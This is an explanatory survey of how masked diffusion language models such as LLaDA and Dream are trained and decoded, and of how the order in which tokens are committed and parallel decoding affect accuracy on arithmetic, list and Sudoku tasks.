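# Generation order and reasoning quality in diffusion language models

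## How diffusion language models generate text, and what order means in them

A diffusion language model starts with positions that carry no information, usually mask symbols, and turns them into words over multiple passes. It sometimes fills in several words per pass, and not necessarily from left to right. Most widely used language models are autoregressive, which means they generate one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on all the tokens before it.

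The difference matters for reasoning because language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. An autoregressive model that does this generates the steps first, but a diffusion model may fix the last line of its response while the lines above are still blank, then fill them with reasoning that leads to the conclusion already in place. The finished text can look the same in both cases. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested how often diffusion models settle on the answer first and whether their answers are worse for it, with mixed results.

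Diffusion came to language from image generation, where a network learns to remove noise from a picture gradually. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first attempts on text to 2021. Text has no obvious counterpart to a slightly noisy pixel, so researchers had to decide what noise should mean for text. Some add numerical noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Others replace tokens with random ones, which produces models that can revise words they have already written. Nearly all the experiments on order use masked diffusion models, which learn from a simpler kind of noise that replaces tokens with a mask symbol. Sahoo, Arriola and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, showed that this approach works better than earlier results had suggested, and versions with several billion parameters appeared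 in 2025.

### Learning to fill blanks

An autoregressive model rests on the chain rule of probability. For a text of n tokens,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The network learns the factors on the right-hand side, each of which is the probability of a token given everything to its left. It then generates text by working through these factors in sequence, so it produces tokens in the order they appear on the page.

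Masked diffusion models instead learn to fill in hidden tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training procedure for LLaDA, the model used in most of the later experiments. For each training text, the procedure draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1, then hides each token independently with probability t. The network must predict all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones, including those to the right. A tutorial, ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM*, illustrates this with a thirteen-word sentence about the inventor of the parallelogram. At t = 0.2, three words are hidden, and the rest make them fairly easy to guess. At t = 0.8, only "invented", "means", "exact" and "vengeance" remain visible, and the network has to spread its probability over more candidates for each hidden word.

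The training loss for one masked text is

loss = −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), where the sum runs over the masked positions i.

Training lowers the average of this quantity over many texts, values of t and random maskings. The logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy penalty, which is small when the network gave the true token a high probability and large when it did not. The weight 1/t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating. In a text of 100 tokens, t = 0.2 masks about 20 tokens and each counts five times, while t = 0.8 masks about 80 and each counts 1.25 times. Nie and colleagues explain that this weight also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to real text. BERT, an earlier model with a similar fill-in task, masked a fixed share of the tokens, so its training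 never included the almost fully masked text that generation has to start from.

The same loss has another form that explains the freedom of order. The chain rule does not care how one numbers the positions. For any order o₁, o₂, …, oₙ,

p(x) = Π p(token at position oⱼ | tokens at positions o₁, …, oⱼ₋₁), where the product runs over j from 1 to n.

Each factor is the probability of one token given some scattered set of others, which is what the network learned to predict in training. Nie and colleagues, drawing on earlier proofs, point out that the masked loss equals an autoregressive loss averaged over all possible orders. Accordingly, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, explicitly condition the model's likelihood on the decoding order. The same network can therefore be used with any order, and users can choose one at generation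 time without retraining.

The order in which a diffusion language model fills in tokens can affect what it generates, because trained networks only approximate the conditional probabilities and experimenters often choose the most likely token instead of sampling. If the probabilities were exact and tokens were sampled from them one at a time, any order fixed in advance would produce the same distribution of texts.

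### From a blank canvas to finished text

Generation begins with a choice of length. The fixed stretch of output positions is the canvas, and at the start every position on it holds a mask. The model then runs a loop:

1. Pass the prompt and the current canvas through the network, which returns a probability for every possible token at every masked position.
2. Take a candidate token at each masked position, usually the likeliest.
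3. Commit some of the candidates, so that they stay visible from now on, and leave masks on the rest.
4. Repeat until no masks remain.

Each pass through the loop is a denoising step. The model makes new predictions in step 1 of each pass because the tokens it has just committed are now part of the context. A position that was uncertain when the sequence was blank may become obvious once its neighbours are filled in.

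With n positions and K steps, the standard schedule commits n/K tokens per step. Nie and colleagues tested decoding methods with 512 positions and 256 steps, or two tokens per step. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) use 256 positions and 256 steps, which they describe as the common set-up in earlier work. At one token per step, a diffusion model needs as many passes as an autoregressive model. Using fewer steps makes generation faster but causes errors among tokens committed together, since the model chooses each of them without knowing the others.

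A response can be shorter than the canvas. During instruction training, Nie and colleagues padded short responses with end-of-text tokens, and the model learned to fill unused positions with them. The software removes these tokens after generation. Canvas length hardly affected LLaDA's accuracy on grade-school word problems (75.3% with 256 positions, 73.8% with 512, and 75.3% with 1,024), but the padding strongly affects decoding order.

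Many papers call step 3 "remasking" because the model predicts every masked position and the procedure then masks most of them again. LLaDA's standard algorithm remasks only new predictions, so a token kept after one round is never masked again. The term can be confusing because some other decoders also remask tokens kept in earlier rounds, as ICLR Blogposts describes. In those decoders, a visible token is not yet final.

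### Which blanks to fill first

The loop doesn't specify which candidates to commit. The textbook rule picks positions at random, because training hid them at random. Most experimenters instead use confidence-based decoding, which commits the most probable tokens first. Papers usually call this "low-confidence remasking", because the least probable tokens are masked again. Nie and colleagues report that switching from random selection to this method raised accuracy on the word problems from 52.3% to 64.7% for the base version of LLaDA, before instruction training.

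Confidence can be defined as the probability of the top token, but ICLR Blogposts also lists entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, and margin, the gap between the top token and the runner-up. These measures can rank positions differently. For example, one position might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 for three tokens, while another has 0.50 for one token and 0.01 for each of fifty others. The top probabilities are equal, but margin favours the second position (0.49 against 0.02), while entropy favours the first, where two tokens hold nearly all the probability. Some schedules commit every token above a confidence threshold, so the number committed per step varies with the model's confidence. Under all these rules, the safest tokens are often punctuation and stock phrasing, so the outer shape of a response may be in place before its content.

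Unrestricted decoding lets any masked position on the canvas commit at any step. Block decoding, also called semi-autoregressive decoding, cuts the canvas into blocks and completes them from left to right, with free order inside each block. The usual block has 32 positions. (Some other models have the blocks built into their training as well; in LLaDA they exist only at decoding time.)

Nie and colleagues introduced blocks into LLaDA's decoding because of the padding. End-of-text tokens are so common in the instruction data that they are easy to predict with high confidence, and a purely confidence-based rule therefore commits far too many of them. The results on the word problems are striking:

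| Choice of positions | LLaDA-8B Base | LLaDA-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3% | 72.0% |
| Confidence-based, unrestricted | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Confidence-based, in blocks of 32 | 64.4% | 73.8% |

Decoding in blocks makes no real difference for the base model, which never saw the padding, but the instruction-tuned model doesn't work without it. Anyone who compares free order with restricted order on the instruction-tuned model has to deal with the padding first, or the comparison will mostly measure responses that ended too soon. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) artificially lowers the confidence of end-of-text tokens to test unrestricted decoding without this problem.

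Block length controls how freely the procedure can choose which position to commit next. A block as long as the canvas gives unrestricted decoding. With a block of one position, the procedure must always commit the left-most mask. The order o₁, o₂, …, oₙ is then 1, 2, …, n, every prediction depends only on the prompt and the tokens to its left, and the any-order formula reduces to the autoregressive one. The network still takes in the whole canvas, but the positions to the right hold only masks, so they can convey only how much room remains. Because the same weights can run in free order and in strict left-to-right order, an experiment can compare the two without changing the network.

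Horvitz and colleagues found that common any-order decoders either fill a large share of tokens from left to right anyway (nearly half on the word problems) or do worse than plain left-to-right decoding. In some of the exceptions, the model commits to a wrong answer first and then writes a justification for it.

### Displayed order, commitment order and settling

Claims about what a diffusion model "does first" can refer to any of several orders, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

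Displayed order is the order of the tokens in the output text. The prompt largely controls it, for example by telling the model to put the answer first or last.

Commitment order is the order in which tokens become permanent. Anyone who runs the model can log it exactly by recording the step after which each position's token stays visible. It directly affects the text, because each committed token is part of the context for the positions still blank. Yeom and colleagues use it to define an answer-first trajectory. They take the median step at which the answer tokens commit and subtract the median step for the reasoning that precedes the answer in the text, with both steps expressed as fractions of the run. If the result is negative, the trajectory is answer-first. The median is a convenient but fairly crude cutoff, because an answer that commits after 60% of the reasoning tokens does not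 count as answer-first, even if the decisive calculation is among the remaining 40%.

Another order is the one in which predictions settle. At every step the network returns its best prediction for every masked position, including the many that the procedure does not commit. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracks these predictions separately from the committed text. A prediction has settled once it stops changing, which can happen long before the token is committed. Unlike commitment, settling can be confirmed only in hindsight, since a prediction that has held steady for fifty steps might still change at the next one.

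Even a full record of settling would not reveal the network's inner workings. Yeom and colleagues note that their log shows the visible, irreversible order but not the order of computation inside the network. An early best guess at the answer shows only that the output layer already ranks that answer highest. The network may have calculated the sum in a single pass or guessed correctly by chance.

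### A small invented example

In a made-up example, a model is given the problem "Mia buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The model has a canvas of six positions and commits one token per step. A good response would be "Bought 12 left 7 Answer 7". Positions 1 to 4 hold the reasoning, with one number for each calculation, and position 6 holds the answer.

The table below shows a run with unrestricted, confidence-based decoding. Each cell gives the model's current best guess and its probability. The token committed at each step is in bold, and cells without a number hold tokens committed earlier.

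| Step | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bought 0.80 | 12 0.45 | left 0.50 | 7 0.30 | **Answer 0.97** | 2 0.40 |
| 2 | **Bought 0.86** | 12 0.48 | left 0.55 | 7 0.32 | Answer | 2 0.61 |
| 3 | Bought | 12 0.55 | left 0.60 | 7 0.35 | Answer | **2 0.64** |
| 4 | Bought | 12 0.52 | **left 0.83** | 2 0.70 | Answer | 2 |
| 5 | Bought | 12 0.58 | left | **2 0.90** | Answer | 2 |
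| 6 | Bought | **12 0.66** | left | 2 | Answer | 2 |

The model predicts the label "Answer" with the highest confidence, so it commits that token first. With the label in place, the model's confidence in a wrong answer, 2 (perhaps from 3 + 4 − 5), rises, and at step 3 it is the highest by a small margin. The best guess at position 4 had been 7, the correct remainder, but once the 2 is visible at the end of the line, that guess changes to agree with it.

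The finished page reads "Bought 12 left 2 Answer 2". The log shows that the wrong answer came before the wrong subtraction, which followed from it. A reader who takes the displayed order for the order of events would instead conclude that the model multiplied correctly, made a mistake in the subtraction and copied it into the answer. The median rule classes this as an answer-first trajectory, because the answer committed at step 3 and the reasoning tokens committed at steps 2, 4, 5 and 6, with a median of 4.5. The order in which tokens settled is different again. The 12 was the best guess at position 2 from the first step, but it was the last token to commit.

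Decoding the same canvas from left to right changes the outcome. The first pass is identical because the canvas is still blank, but the procedure must now commit "Bought" first, even though the model gives "Answer" a higher probability.

| Step | Token committed | Best guess at position 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bought 0.80 | 2 (0.40) |
| 2 | 12 0.50 | 2 (0.41) |
| 3 | left 0.72 | 7 (0.52) |
| 4 | 7 0.85 | 7 (0.60) |
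| 5 | Answer 0.99 | 7 (0.90) |
| 6 | 7 0.97 | committed |

At step 2, the model has to commit the 12 at a probability of only 0.50. Committing it corrects the answer, because once the 12 is visible, the guess at position 6 changes to 7 and stays there. The answer settles at step 3, but the model doesn't commit it until step 6, so the last steps of a strict left-to-right run can also come after the outcome has stopped changing.

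The example is contrived to favor left-to-right decoding. If the early guess had been 7, free order would have done no harm, and if the forced token at step 2 had been wrong, left-to-right decoding would have carried the mistake forward. Block decoding would only partly constrain the order. With two blocks of three positions, the model would have to commit the 12 before the answer, but the subtraction and the answer would share a block, so it could still commit them in either order.

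### The models and the tests

Three models account for most of the experiments.

LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, and then on 4.5 million pairs of instructions and responses. Its architecture is close to that of ordinary language models, except that each position can use information from positions to its right as well as its left. The instruction-tuned version scored about the same as Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B on grade-school word problems (78.6% against 78.3%), but lower on a programming test (47.6% against 59.8%).

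LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA-8B after a further round of training. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a whole response for a masked diffusion model, so it has to be estimated from random maskings, and the estimates are noisy. Zhu and colleagues reduced the noise, partly by using the same maskings for the model being trained and the fixed copy used as its reference. Training on 350,000 pairs raised scores by 4.7 points on the word problems and 3.0 on the programming test. Because the two models are so closely related, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

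In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built Dream-7B from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, which they trained further on 580 billion tokens with the masked diffusion loss. An autoregressive network uses its internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, and Dream keeps this one-place shift to preserve what the network had learned. Ye and colleagues also weighted the loss so that a masked token counts for more when visible tokens are close to it. Dream may well have kept some left-to-right tendencies from its autoregressive training, which makes the comparison with LLaDA interesting. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the two models differ in training data, loss and starting point, and Yeom and colleagues caution that contrasts among these models do not isolate any one training choice.

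The same four benchmarks recur throughout:

- GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic with word problems that take several steps; its test set has 1,319 questions.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from mathematics competitions and is much harder for these models.
- HumanEval asks for a Python function that matches a written description, and runs tests on the result.
- MBPP asks for short, basic Python programs, and also checks them by running tests.

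All three are small research models, and newer models have overtaken them. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens, that gained 14.5 points on competition mathematics and 16.5 on HumanEval. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scales diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. Researchers still use the older models largely because their weights are public and every denoising step is easy to log. These models' scores are weak evidence of what diffusion models can do now, and patterns in their generation order may or may not hold at larger scale.

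## Fewer denoising steps: what speed costs in accuracy

To fill a canvas of 256 positions, a diffusion model commits one token per step if it takes 256 denoising steps, four if it takes 64, and eight if it takes 32. Diffusion models need to save steps because each pass takes more computation than an autoregressive model's. An autoregressive model stores and reuses its intermediate results for earlier tokens, while a standard masked diffusion model recomputes the whole canvas at every step.

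When a model commits several tokens in the same step, they have no order among themselves, so the model can't choose any of them based on the others. In the invented example about Mia's pens, the first pass gave 7 as the best guess for the remainder and 2 for the final answer. Committing both at once would have produced "left 7 Answer 2", which contradicts itself.

### What independent choices lose

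Suppose a response should name an American city, and the training data have "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A network that has learned this perfectly gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. These are marginal probabilities. Each describes a single position and carries no information about which words go together. A decoder that samples both words in one step therefore produces this:

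| Name | In the data | Sampled in one step |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% |

Half of the outputs are mixed names. Two steps prevent this, because once the network has generated "New", it gives "York" a probability of 100%.

The size of the loss has a name, total correlation. It is the sum of the entropies of the separate tokens minus the entropy of the tokens taken together:

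C = H(first word) + H(second word) − H(both words) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

A bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. In the data, one toss determines both words, but the one-step decoder uses a separate toss for each.

Choosing the most likely word at each position, instead of sampling, only sometimes helps. If the data have "New York" 40% of the time, "Mexico City" 30% and "Kansas City" 30%, then the most likely first word is "New", at 40%, and the most likely second word is "City", at 60%. A decoder that fills both positions in the same step therefore writes "New City". Confidence-based decoding with one token per step would choose "City" first and then either "Mexico" or "Kansas", both of which correctly complete the name.

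Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, prove a general version. However well the network is trained, the gap between the texts it generates and the real ones (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between distributions) is at least

The sum Σ C(tokens committed at this step | prompt and tokens committed earlier) runs over the steps, and each term is an average over the data.

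With one token per step, every term is zero. Using fewer steps never reduces the loss, even with the best possible grouping of tokens, and usually increases it. More training cannot remove this loss, since the formula already assumes exact marginal probabilities. The loss does depend on which tokens are grouped, and the model can commit two tokens together without adding to it if they are independent or if the prompt fully determines them.

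### Fluent text and correct text

How much this loss matters depends on what the text is for. Suppose a decoder commits two tokens per step and each step has a 1% chance of producing a clash. A 256-token text takes 128 steps and has about a 28% chance of containing no clashes (0.99¹²⁸). For a 1,024-token text, that chance falls to 0.6%, even though the rate of clashes per line is the same. A reader who wants a pleasant paragraph may not mind a few clashes, but a single one can invalidate a proof or break a program.

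Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, formalise this contrast in two theorems. The favourable one concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text token by token. It covers n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. For any tolerance ε, there is a masking schedule that brings the logarithm of the perplexity within 4ε · log(vocabulary size) of the optimum, plus any error left from training, in roughly (n − 1)/εⁿ steps. Above a certain minimum text length, this number of steps does not depend on how long the text is, but it rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks. For n = 3, halving ε multiplies the steps by eight.

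The unfavourable theorem concerns the sequence error rate, the probability that a generated text contains anything impossible in the language. Feng and colleagues consider languages defined by hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unseen states and emitting a token from each. They prove that for one such language, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, a diffusion model gets more than half of its sequences wrong if the number of steps is no more than a certain constant multiple of the text's length. This holds for any masking schedule, even if the network is very well trained. To bring the error rate down to half or less for this language, the number of steps therefore has to grow at least in proportion to length.

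The theorem is narrower than summaries of it suggest, including the paper's own abstract. It proves that such a language exists, not that every language or reasoning task behaves the same way. Copying the prompt, for example, needs only one step at any length. The proof also assumes a sampler that unmasks positions at random according to a schedule, so it doesn't cover confidence-based decoding, which nearly everyone uses for reasoning.

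The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to come close to the perplexity of autoregressive models. Even at 2,048 steps, however, their sequence error rate was still higher, while the autoregressive models made no errors. On ordinary English, a small diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT2-medium, an older autoregressive model of similar size, using 32 steps for 1,024 tokens. It used one thirty-second as many passes, but the measured speed-up was only 2.28 times, which gives a rough idea of how much longer each diffusion pass takes. On GSM8K, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters lost accuracy sharply once the number of steps fell below the sequence length.

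### Tasks that break when tokens commit together

Nobody can calculate the total correlation of real English, so Kang and colleagues began with list operations, whose total correlation can be calculated exactly. It is zero for copying a list or replacing the item at a stated position, because the prompt determines every token. Replacing an item at a random position gives a total correlation above zero, but never more than about 1.44 bits, however long the list. For shuffling, total correlation grows without limit as the list gets longer, because placing an item in one position rules it out of all the others.

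When a model shuffles four items, accuracy falls quickly as it decodes more items per step. With one item per step, an ideal model always succeeds. With two per step, the first pair avoids a repeat with probability 12/16 and the second with probability 2/4, so 37.5% of the lists are valid. With all four at once, only 9.4% are. Random replacement, which changes one item in a list, fails differently. In a list of ten, each position has a 90% chance of keeping its item, so a decoder that takes the most likely token at every position in a single step replaces nothing. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-1.5 on these operations and found accuracies that matched the formulas.

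Their benchmark, ParallelBench, tests the same operations in plainer settings. It has 17 tasks, nearly all with 100 examples each. In ten of them, the model is given a queue of named customers and must copy, sort, reverse or shuffle it, or insert, remove or replace a customer, either at a stated position or at random. Another five ask for a summary, a paraphrase, or a sentence containing four given words (at three levels of difficulty), which a program checks for grammar. The last two are small number puzzles.

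As LLaDA-1.5 commits more tokens per step, its accuracy drops on some tasks more than others, roughly as the theory predicts. Copying stays almost perfect, while shuffling falls from almost perfect to zero, faster than any other queue task reported alongside it. With one token per step, LLaDA-1.5 is nearly perfect at replacing a random customer but gets less than half right when it must replace the customer at a stated position. With more tokens per step, accuracy on the harder task hardly changes, while accuracy on the easier one collapses. A task can therefore be difficult for the model and still lose little accuracy when decoded in parallel. In the writing tasks, grammar is nearly perfect at one token per step and then deteriorates, slowly for paraphrases and quickly for sentences built from unrelated words, where the prompt leaves most of the sentence open.

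The errors look as if words were chosen without knowledge of their neighbours. At two tokens per step, LLaDA-1.5 shuffled a queue containing Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez into one containing "Jessica Lopez" and "Tyler Martin". It also wrote "an disrespectful student" and "she drinks drinks after dinner".

Kang and colleagues also compared different models on longer queues of 15 customers. In the table, the two diffusion models commit two tokens per step, and the two autoregressive models generate one at a time. The last row gives the share of sentences with correct grammar.

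| Task | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the queue | 99% | 91% | 100% | 65% |
| Shuffle the queue | 18% | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| Replace at a stated position | 15% | 27% | 23% | 16% |
| Replace at random | 70% | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Sentence from unrelated words | 72% | 56% | 99% | 98% |

Dream doesn't fit the pattern well. At two tokens per step, it shuffles about as accurately as the autoregressive model it was built from. This may be because the formulas assume a model with no preference among the valid orders. If a model strongly favours one reordering, the tokens are nearly determined in advance, so those generated in the same step are unlikely to conflict. Dream would then be poor at shuffling in the ordinary sense but still score well, because the benchmark accepts any changed order.

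Fine-tuning helps distinguish errors caused by a lack of skill from those caused by parallel decoding. After LLaDA-1.5 was trained on each task, its accuracy at replacing the customer at a stated position rose from below 50% to nearly 100%, and stayed high with several tokens per step. Its accuracy on random replacement and shuffling still fell when it decoded several tokens per step. Writing out reasoning first reduced the loss but took eight times as many output tokens, which undercuts the purpose of decoding in parallel. Autoregressive models can have the same problem. When Kang and colleagues forced Medusa, a system that adds extra prediction heads to an autoregressive model, to accept two tokens per step without its usual check, quality dropped significantly even on copying.

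At two tokens per step, smaller blocks made grammar worse but improved results on the queue tasks. Grammar suffered because small blocks make the model commit neighbouring tokens together, and in ordinary prose neighbouring tokens depend on each other most. The queue tasks improved because working from left to right kept the names aligned with the quotation marks and commas around them.

### Reasoning that needs its own earlier lines

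Parallel decoding can get a calculation wrong even when its tokens have no total correlation. In 23 × 17 + 9, the prompt fixes both the product, 391, and the final result, 400, so an ideal network would give each number a probability close to one on a blank canvas. A real network may be unable to multiply and add in a single pass, and does better at the addition once 391 is visible. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues, 2025) mathematically separates joint dependence error, which comes from treating related tokens as independent, from model error, which comes from wrong predictions for single positions. These predictions often improve as the canvas fills up.

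*Beyond Surface Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this tension a "parallel-sequential contradiction", because parallel decoding produces several steps of an argument at once, but each step needs the one before it. The paper argues formally that if a small change early in a chain of reasoning alters everything after it, a prediction that skips ahead has high entropy, and a model trained to minimise its loss does better by going through the steps in order. It predicts that diffusion models will decode in parallel when they can produce the answer directly and drift towards left-to-right order when they can't. Sample runs fit this prediction. For the equation x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model may write the quadratic formula and the solution x = −1 within a few denoising steps of each other, while on harder problems the answers appear later in the run.

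Using fewer denoising steps lowered accuracy on BigGSM, a set of word problems that need long calculations. For responses of about 80 tokens on a canvas of 128, accuracy fell by more than 10% with 64 steps and by about 40% with 32. Chen and colleagues conclude that the number of steps should at least match the planned length of the response, which would leave no saving in passes. Adding more steps improved accuracy by steadily smaller amounts up to 512 steps, after which it levelled off. They also report that too many steps reduce accuracy, but the drop they show, from 44.92% to 44.43%, is too small to support that conclusion.

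They also tested the contradiction with prompts. Asking LLaDA to plan and then solve the problem in order lowered its average over four benchmarks from 47.6% to 40.1%, while a prompt designed to encourage parallel work raised it from 47.6% to 52.3%. Dream's scores moved in the same directions. These results suggest that the contradiction affects accuracy, but they can't show that it is the cause because all four models in the comparison are diffusion models. Some of these prompts might have hurt an autoregressive model of the same quality too.

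Some evidence seems to conflict with the 40% loss on BigGSM. When Kang and colleagues ran LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K and the MATH benchmark with more and more tokens per step, accuracy fell only slightly, far less than on their own tasks. Part of the difference probably lies in the problems, as BigGSM was chosen for long chains of calculation. Part may lie in the canvas length. A short solution on a long canvas leaves many positions to padding, which the model can fill many at a time without hurting accuracy, so a run averaging four tokens per step may decode fewer per step within the solution itself. The number of steps is therefore meaningful only relative to the length of the actual response.

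### Committing more tokens only when it is safe

Adaptive samplers vary the number of tokens committed per step according to the network's predictions, rather than committing the same number in easy and hard stretches. The simplest uses a confidence threshold. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the Fast-dLLM software as committing every token whose probability reaches a set threshold, such as 0.9, or the single most probable token if none does, so that the run can continue. A variant commits the largest number K of tokens for which (K + 1)(1 − c) < γ, where c is the probability of the least certain token in the group. With γ = 1, every probability must be above 0.8 in a group of four and above 0.9 in a group of nine.

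A confidence threshold can accept tokens that are each likely to be right but cannot all be right together. In random replacement on the list of ten, every "keep" has a probability of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.85 accepts all ten at once. The probability that all ten are right is zero, because one item is always replaced.

The entropy-bounded sampler of Ben-Hamu and colleagues addresses the combination more directly. At each step it works as follows:

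1. Run the network and compute the entropy of its prediction at every masked position.
2. Sort the positions from most to least certain.
3. Go down the list, keeping a running sum of the entropies, and subtract the largest entropy so far.
4. Commit all positions up to the last one at which this difference is still within a chosen limit γ.

Here is an invented step with γ = 0.1 and entropies in bits:

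| Position in sorted list | Entropy | Running sum | Sum minus largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The sampler commits the first four tokens and leaves the fifth masked. It accepts the fourth despite its fairly high entropy because the other three are almost certain whatever it turns out to be, so a conflict is unlikely. The rule allows this by subtracting the largest entropy from the sum. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the result is an upper limit on the group's total correlation. In the New York example, each position has an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 2 − 1 = 1, and the sampler commits only one of the words.

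Speed-ups from such methods depend heavily on the baseline. On MBPP, Dream's base model solved 58.8% of the programming problems when it generated one token per step on a canvas of 512 tokens. The entropy-bounded sampler solved 58% and cut the number of passes from 512 to 85, about a sixfold reduction. Much of that saving came from unneeded text after the end of the program, since the programs were only about 50 tokens long. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens and stopped at the end of the program, the sampler took 21 passes instead of 65, making it about three times faster at nearly the same accuracy. They put the real gain at two to three times.

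Horvitz and colleagues compared several adaptive samplers on a canvas of 256 tokens with blocks of 32, writing "The answer is" near the end of the canvas before decoding. They tested the two rules above and their own method, multi-token entropy decoding, which commits tokens whose individual entropies are below a limit, up to a maximum number per step. The table gives accuracy, with the speed-up over one token per step in brackets. None of these runs used early exit, which can save further steps.

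| Sampler | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, MATH-500 | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 79.4% | 33.4% | 79.8% | 35.6% |
| Multi-token entropy | 79.9% (2.7×) | 33.4% (1.8×) | 79.2% (1.9×) | 35.6% (1.7×) |
| Entropy-bounded | 79.5% (2.8×) | 34.6% (2.2×) | 77.6% (2.0×) | 32.2% (1.9×) |
| Confidence threshold | 79.0% (3.3×) | 33.2% (2.7×) | 78.0% (2.2×) | 32.0% (2.2×) |

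LLaDA loses almost no accuracy at the higher speed. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, differences of half a point are well within chance. Dream gains less speed and seems to lose accuracy with some samplers, though a gap of three points on 500 problems is not conclusive either. The speed-ups are again relative to filling the entire canvas, so some of the gain may come from positions that the solution didn't use. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the rule that a reasoning model needs one step per token. Much of a worked solution is predictable, such as a repeated number or the rest of a stock phrase, and a sampler that finds those places can fill several tokens per step there and use single-token steps for the rest.

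On ParallelBench, a cautious confidence threshold did better than any fixed number of tokens per step. At more aggressive settings, accuracy fell abruptly because the sampler sometimes decoded many tokens at once. No single setting suited every task. In the list experiments, changing the threshold had opposite effects on shuffling and random replacement.

To estimate how much improvement is possible, Kang and colleagues picked the best threshold for each example after the fact. This was more accurate than any fixed threshold and much faster at comparable accuracy. It overestimates the possible improvement, because choosing with knowledge of the correct answer also counts thresholds that succeeded by luck. Of the newer methods they tried on LLaDA-1.5, only WINO did better than the ordinary threshold, and even WINO remained far below the per-example result. *Roll Out and Roll Back* (2026) distinguishes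 WINO from samplers that only adjust how many tokens they commit, because WINO can take back tokens it has already written.

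## Sudoku and planning puzzles: where a free order helps

In a Sudoku puzzle, some blank cells can be deduced from the clues almost at once, while others stay open until most of the board is full. The easy cells vary from puzzle to puzzle and don't follow reading order. A model that writes the board row by row must commit to the top row first, even when all the easy cells are at the bottom. Choosing the order freely should therefore help on Sudoku if it helps on any task.

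In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a masked diffusion model with 6 million parameters on 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles that seven fixed strategies can solve without trial and error. They then ran the same trained model while choosing the next cells to fill at random, by the probability of the most likely digit, or by margin, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely digits. They compared it with autoregressive models with 42 million parameters, including one trained without information about solving order and another trained on examples that included a good order for each puzzle.

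They ran the same comparison with a 19-million-parameter diffusion model on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order information | 9.7% | not reported | 80.3% |
| Autoregressive, taught the order | 87.2% | 32.6% | 91.2% |
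| Diffusion, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion, largest margin first | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |

The rise from 6.9% to 89.5% came without any change to the weights. The diffusion model also did slightly better than an autoregressive model seven times its size that had been shown the order. Its lead grew to 17 points on the harder set, about a million puzzles that need backtracking or a strategy absent from the training data.

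On Sudoku, however, nearly all of the gain depends on using the margin rule. The more common rule, highest probability first, reached only 18.5% accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that several digits often have similar probabilities in a Sudoku cell, and that the top probability alone doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The margin rule leaves such cells for later. But this explanation only works if the small network's probabilities are inaccurate. If they were accurate, a digit given 52% would be right 52% of the time, whether or not another digit had a similar probability.

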